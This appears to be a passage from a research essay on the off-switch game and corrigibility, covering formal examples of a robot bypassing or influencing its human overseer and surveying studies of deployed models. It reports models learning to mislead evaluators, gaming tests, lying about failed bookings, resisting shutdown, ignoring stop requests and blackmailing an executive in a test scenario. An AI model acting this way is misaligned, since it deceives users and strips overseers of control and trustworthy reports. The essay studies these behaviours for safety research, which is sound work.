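If the payoffs are 500 instead of 5 and the error rate stays the same, the robot can gain 100 times as much by influencing the human. At a 20% error rate, it can gain at most 1 in the running example, so a penalty of 2 would deter it. With the larger payoffs it can gain up to 100, so the same penalty would not. A penalty of 0.1, which was enough for error rates up to 2%, is now enough only up to 0.02%. A penalty that reflects a minute of the human's time, or her dislike of being manipulated, doesn't grow just because the decision matters more.

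This argument depends on the error rate staying fixed. In the Boltzmann model, the human errs less often when more is at stake, and her expected loss on an action worth U either way is

U / (1 + exp(U/β))

where a larger β means a noisier human. The loss is largest when U is about 1.28β, and it is then only about 0.28β. For the human who errs 20% of the time over 5 units, β is about 3.6, so her expected loss is never much more than 1, however high the stakes. At 500 it is practically zero.

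The two models therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the most important decisions, and which one applies depends on why she makes mistakes. She may well be less careless when she sees that a lot is at stake, but seeing this doesn't make her better informed. If she can't tell whether a program will crash her computer, she will make the same mistake whether her loss from the crash is 5 or 500.

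### Better information and less deference

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, the obvious way to correct mistakes that come from ignorance, can lead the robot to ask her less often. In their partially observable off-switch game, the human and the robot each see part of the state of the world. The human is rational, asking her carries no penalty, and the players share a payoff and start from the same probabilities.

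The payoffs of the file-deletion game show why the robot bypasses the human. She sees only the row of the payoff table, and the robot sees only the column.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

She refuses on version 1.0 and allows the code on version 2.0, which is right for new code but wrong on both versions for old code. Running old code without asking therefore raises the average payoff from 1 to 7/4.

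If the robot could tell her which code it had, the payoff would be 2. So telling her is worth 1/4 to a robot that can bypass her and 1 to a robot that can't.

Garber and colleagues then change what the human knows. In a second game, her version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
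| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of her version number, she refuses the code when the digit is 1 and allows it when it is 2. The robot then does best by always asking, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, she refuses on 1.0 but allows the code on 1.1. This is right for code B, but with code A she blocks a payoff of +1 on 1.0 and allows a payoff of −2 on 1.1. The robot therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B.

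The human is better off with the full version number, which raises the payoff to 4/3. The payoff would have risen to 7/6 even if the robot had kept asking every time. Garber and colleagues use an earlier result on games with common interests to show that better information for either player never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together. But better information also makes new combinations of actions possible, and the best of these may leave the human fewer decisions.

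Making the robot more ignorant doesn't reliably help either, although uncertainty makes it defer in the original game. Suppose a robot can fix the bugs in a programmer's code. Fixing few, some or many bugs is worth 2, 3 or 4 if she is a novice, and −4, −1 or 2 if she is an expert, because the robot sometimes introduces new bugs. Only she knows her skill, and all six combinations of skill and number of bugs are equally likely. If the robot asks, a novice allows the fix and an expert refuses.

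A robot that can tell all three amounts apart asks when there are few or some bugs, and fixes many bugs without asking because that is good for both kinds of programmer. The average payoff is 11/6. Now suppose the robot can distinguish only "few" from "more than few". When there are more than few, an expert gets −1 or 2, an average of 0.5, so the robot goes ahead without asking. It now asks one third of the time instead of two thirds, and the payoff falls to 5/3 because the robot can't tell a case in which it should ask from one in which it needn't.

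### Messages

Letting the robot send a message can also reduce deference, if the message can't carry everything the robot knows. In an example from the same paper, the robot sees X, Y or Z. Let X and Y each have a probability of 5% and Z a probability of 90%. The human is in one of four equally likely situations, and only she knows which. The table shows each payoff multiplied by the probability of what the robot sees, so the average payoff is the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

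| Her situation | Robot sees X | Robot sees Y | Robot sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the robot does best to ask every time, and the human allows the action only in situation 4, for a payoff of 7.5. If the robot can send one of two messages, it can tell her whether it sees X or Y, which lets her also allow the action in situation 1 or 2 when it is right. The robot then acts without asking when it sees Z, and the payoff rises to 9.75. With three messages, it can tell her exactly what it sees, and she can make every decision, for a payoff of 10.25. The robot therefore asks 100% of the time with one message (which conveys nothing), 10% of the time with two, and 100% of the time with three.

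(With the payoffs as printed, the two-message robot does equally well if it always asks and uses one message for X and the other for both Y and Z. Raising the entry of 1 to 1.5 breaks the tie in favour of acting without asking and leaves the rest of the pattern unchanged.)

Garber and colleagues state that such games exist for a channel of any size, and the chance of the robot asking can be as small as one likes. A designer therefore can't assume that the robot will almost always defer if the channel carries almost everything.

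Messages from the human to the robot can have the opposite effect. In another game, a robot that hears nothing from her asks 20% of the time and switches itself off otherwise, for a payoff of 1. If she can first send it a single bit about her situation, it asks 40% of the time and the payoff rises to 1.3, so taking her message away makes the robot defer less. But the robot that receives her message also acts without permission 20% of the time, which it never does without the message. Whether the message makes the robot safer depends on whether safety is measured by how often it asks or by how often it acts without permission.

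The robot can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed, and it need never defer if she can tell it everything she has observed. In the file-deletion game, both arrangements are worth 2, so any small difference in effort determines which one is better. If typing her version number is slightly less trouble than reading about the code, the pair does best when the robot decides. Designers who want her to keep the decision have to build the channel that informs her and can't rely on that arrangement having the higher payoff.

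Garber and colleagues argue that a robot bypassing the human matters even when it maximises her payoff in the model, because that payoff may not capture everything she cares about, so maximising it can go against her wishes. Their results show that information can reduce deference but not how often it does, and they acknowledge that their examples may be rare in practice. They leave open what happens when the players start from different beliefs or the human is irrational.

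### A human who ignores why the robot asks

The optimal policy pairs above assume the human knows under what conditions the robot asks and takes this into account. In the file-deletion game, for example, she can infer from a question that the code is new. Garber and colleagues also study a human who makes no such inferences and decides only on what she observes herself. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps about each other. It is also easier for the robot to plan for such a human, since finding the best policy pair is NP-hard even in this one-round game.

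The robot can gain by keeping this human less informed. Suppose six equally likely cases are arranged in a grid, where she sees the row and the robot sees the column.

| | Robot sees A | Robot sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the human sees the exact row, she allows the action only in row 1, because row 2 is worth −0.5 on average. The robot then does best by asking every time, for a payoff of 1/3. If she sees only whether she is in row 3, she allows the action in both rows 1 and 2, because they average 0.25. The robot then asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the payoff rises to 1/2.

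A robot that could keep her from telling the first two rows apart would therefore gain 1/6, even though she is rational about everything she sees and the robot's only goal is to do what is best for her. The gain exists only because she ignores what she could infer from the robot's decision to ask. If she knew that the robot asks only when it sees A, she would allow the action in row 2 as well, and she would get 1/2 while seeing the exact row.

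## What trained AI systems show

Most of the results concern a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility and is unsure what that utility is. Companies build most deployed AI systems differently. A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to produce answers that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* points out that the last step does not encourage the model to stay uncertain about what its user wants. So when a language model misleads someone or ignores a request to stop, this shows that influence is possible and that training can reward it, but not that uncertainty about human goals causes the influence or that more uncertainty would prevent it.

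### Training on approval

A robot in the off-switch game that waits for the human's answer earns π(U)·U on average, where π(U) is the chance of a "yes", so a "yes" to a harmful action lowers its payoff. A system trained for approval earns π(U) alone. In the running example, the two payoffs reward different kinds of influence.

| Influence | Chance she approves | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 2.0 |
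| Honest briefing | 58% | 2.5 |
| Slanted briefing | 70% | 2.5 |
| Pressure until she allows everything | 100% | 1.0 |

A robot that shares the human's payoff would pick one of the briefings, but a system trained for approval would pick pressuring her, which is the worst option for her.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback has this effect on real people. They trained two small models (7 billion parameters each). One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

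| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became barely more accurate. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought to try. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so their carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

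In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators tend to check programs that way. The model thus learned to exploit this habit without any human ratings in its training.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks for a booking and the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This fits the theory of Lang and co-authors about hidden error messages.

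In another setting, a chatbot gave therapy-like advice. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, but it learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged such behaviour only in them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly changed.

Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them. Soares and colleagues had warned that penalizing deception would encourage this kind of response.

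The trained models' written reasoning almost always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. This sounds like the robot that overrules a human for her own good, but the training reward did not measure well-being. Williams and colleagues also warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Their users were also simulated, and training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to show what happens when a model can plan ahead. The 2026 model of an adviser that builds up a person's reliance covers these longer interactions, but only in theory.

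### Asking models to stop

Early tests asked models for their views on shutdown. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Ethan Perez and co-authors found in 2023 that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The 2026 paper cautions that choosing "keep" over "stop" in its own test does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

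The best-known later tests of what models do come from Palisade Research, a non-profit. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked on a simple task and learned partway through that its machine was about to shut down. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. Some models still interfered in up to 97% of trials when explicitly told not to. Telling them not to interfere worked less well in the developer's standing instructions than in the user's message.

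Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's set-up and attributed the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished when the prompt stated that accepting shutdown had priority over the task. An earlier Palisade post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reports that the same kind of clarification reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported the same pattern in simulated trials of a robot controlled by a language model.

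These findings don't contradict each other, since they concern different models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad writes that, for twelve of the models Schlatter and colleagues tested, most results could well count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

Wanting to finish the task would be enough to give a model a reason to resist shutdown, even without any wish to survive, as in Russell's joke about fetching the coffee. But the clarified prompt shows how far these models are from the robot in the off-switch game, which doesn't need anyone to rank its instructions because it takes a request to stop as evidence that continuing is a bad idea.

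A model may also doubt that a shutdown request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues addressed this by letting models check a signature on the request. They inserted requests into recorded work sessions, mostly programming, and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The table gives results for six of the models on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Its last column covers fake requests planted in files and query results, where the model should keep working.

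| Model | Did not stop, could check the signature | Did not stop, no way to check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

When models had no way to check whether a stop request was genuine, those that stopped most reliably for genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot knows who is answering. Suppose instead that someone forges a "stop" with probability f whenever the human, who never errs, would have allowed the action. In the running example, a robot that is 60% sure of its action and free to decide after hearing "stop" will ignore it only if f is above two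 thirds. A robot that is 99% sure will ignore it if f is above about 1%, so checking the source of a request matters most for confident robots.

Models can fail to stop even after confirming that a shutdown request is genuine. These cases made up 61% of the failures to stop in recorded sessions of real developers. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work. Asking for a delay at least alerts the human and gives her time to object. When models couldn't check whether a request was genuine, they silently kept working in 77% of the failures.

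None of these tests involves changing the human's mind, because the shutdown request has already arrived. Another test comes closer. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on commands that halt AI agents, Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company that planned to decommission them, and the models blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. The blackmail was an attempt to influence a shutdown decision. But Anthropic built the scenario to see whether such behaviour could occur, so the rates don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

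*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes instructions for grading how a model responds to news that it will be shut down. A response counts as resistance if the model pleads, bargains, appeals to the user's guilt or tries to get the user to argue against the decision, even if it does so politely. The grade records attempts at influence but doesn't measure whether they would work.

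### How well models persuade people

Researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade people, though on questions other than shutdown. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, talked about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about 8. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

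In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Persuasion that works equally well with false claims is more like pressure, which raises approval whether or not the action is good, than like an honest briefing.

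Suppose a robot could reverse 48% of the human's refusals by arguing with her, whether or not she was right to refuse. In the running example, where she errs 20% of the time, arguing would lower the expected payoff of the robot that is 60% sure from 2.00 to 1.52, so it would accept her refusal. The robot that is 99% sure and can't bypass her would argue, because doing so would raise its expected payoff from 3.95 to 4.41. In this example, persuasive skill would help mainly the robots that are already confident, though an overseer with evidence in front of her may be harder to persuade about a shutdown than people are about a policy.

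AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on giving was no longer detectable after 4.5 months. This fading does little to protect someone who has to answer a robot within minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, so their experiments measure ability rather than whether models will try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful views when asked to. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested had tried in about a quarter of such cases.

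### Assistants trained on assistance games

The systems closest to the theory are assistants trained on assistance games. *AssistanceZero* describes one that helps a person build a house in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs she wants. The assistant predicts the design and her next moves from what she has done so far, and searches ahead for the actions that would help most.

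One trained assistant, working with a simulated human, built about 26% of a house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate an expert helper, built 3% and saved almost no actions. Real players rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The first assistant also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too tall, it removed the other extra blocks.

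This is evidence that a system uncertain about a person's goal can learn to help her and to accept correction. It provides little evidence about influence, because the game has no off switch and no proposals for her to approve. Both players can move around and place or break blocks, and the only hidden fact is the design, which she knows, so the assistant has no private information to hide.

One variant did give the assistant a reason to influence the human. To make training easier, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself. They note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing her from acting so that it could place the blocks.

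Ananthakrishnan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that existing algorithms for assistance games work well in practice, but that designing ones that provably learn to play optimally was still an open problem. *AssistanceZero* leaves language models to future work. It suggests training one in conversation with a simulated user while another model, which knows the user's real task, scores the outcome, so that the language model would get no reward for fooling the simulated user.

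Language models have played games about oversight, deciding when to ask for permission in Overman and Bayati's experiment and whether to disable a monitor in Hudson's. No person made the decision in either case, and neither experiment measured a change in anyone's judgement. A limited search found no experiment in which an assistant that was uncertain about a person's goal, and shared her payoff, could influence her before she decided whether to stop it, though such an experiment may exist.

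### An experiment that would measure the influence

Wen and colleagues' programming task could supply most of the design. An assistant proposes a program, and a participant allows it or stops it. Hidden tests settle whether the program is good. The participant gains money if a good program runs, loses the same amount if a bad one does, and gets nothing if she stops it. Before she decides, the assistant can show her all, some or none of the test results it has, and can add a message. Each participant would work with one of four assistants:

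- one that proposes programs and shows nothing else, to measure how often people err without influence;
- one trained on the participant's payoff, whose confidence matches how often its programs work;
- one trained on the same payoff but made overconfident;
- one trained on approval.

The theory predicts that the overconfident assistant will hide test results that would change the participant's mind but not its own, and that the approval-trained one will push for a "yes" whatever the results are. Only a comparison of the two payoff-trained assistants can show whether uncertainty matters, because they would differ only in their uncertainty. Varying the time limit would test the prediction that an assistant with the participant's payoff has less to gain from influencing her when she makes fewer mistakes.

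Researchers would have to report approval of good and bad programs separately. In the running example, the slanted briefing raises approval of harmful actions from 20% to 25%, and only the separate rates distinguish it from the honest one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, an experiment would need about 1,100 decisions on bad programs per assistant, and more if each participant made many decisions. About 110 decisions would be enough to detect a rise as large as the one Wen and colleagues found.

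The hardest part may be simulating people for training, because an assistant learns to influence whatever kind of person it practises on. AssistanceZero's best simulated human was based on 18 recorded sessions with five players. An assistant trained on a shutdown game would need a simulated human who makes the same mistakes as the participants. Otherwise, if it failed to influence the participants, the reason could just be that it had learned tricks that don't work on real people.
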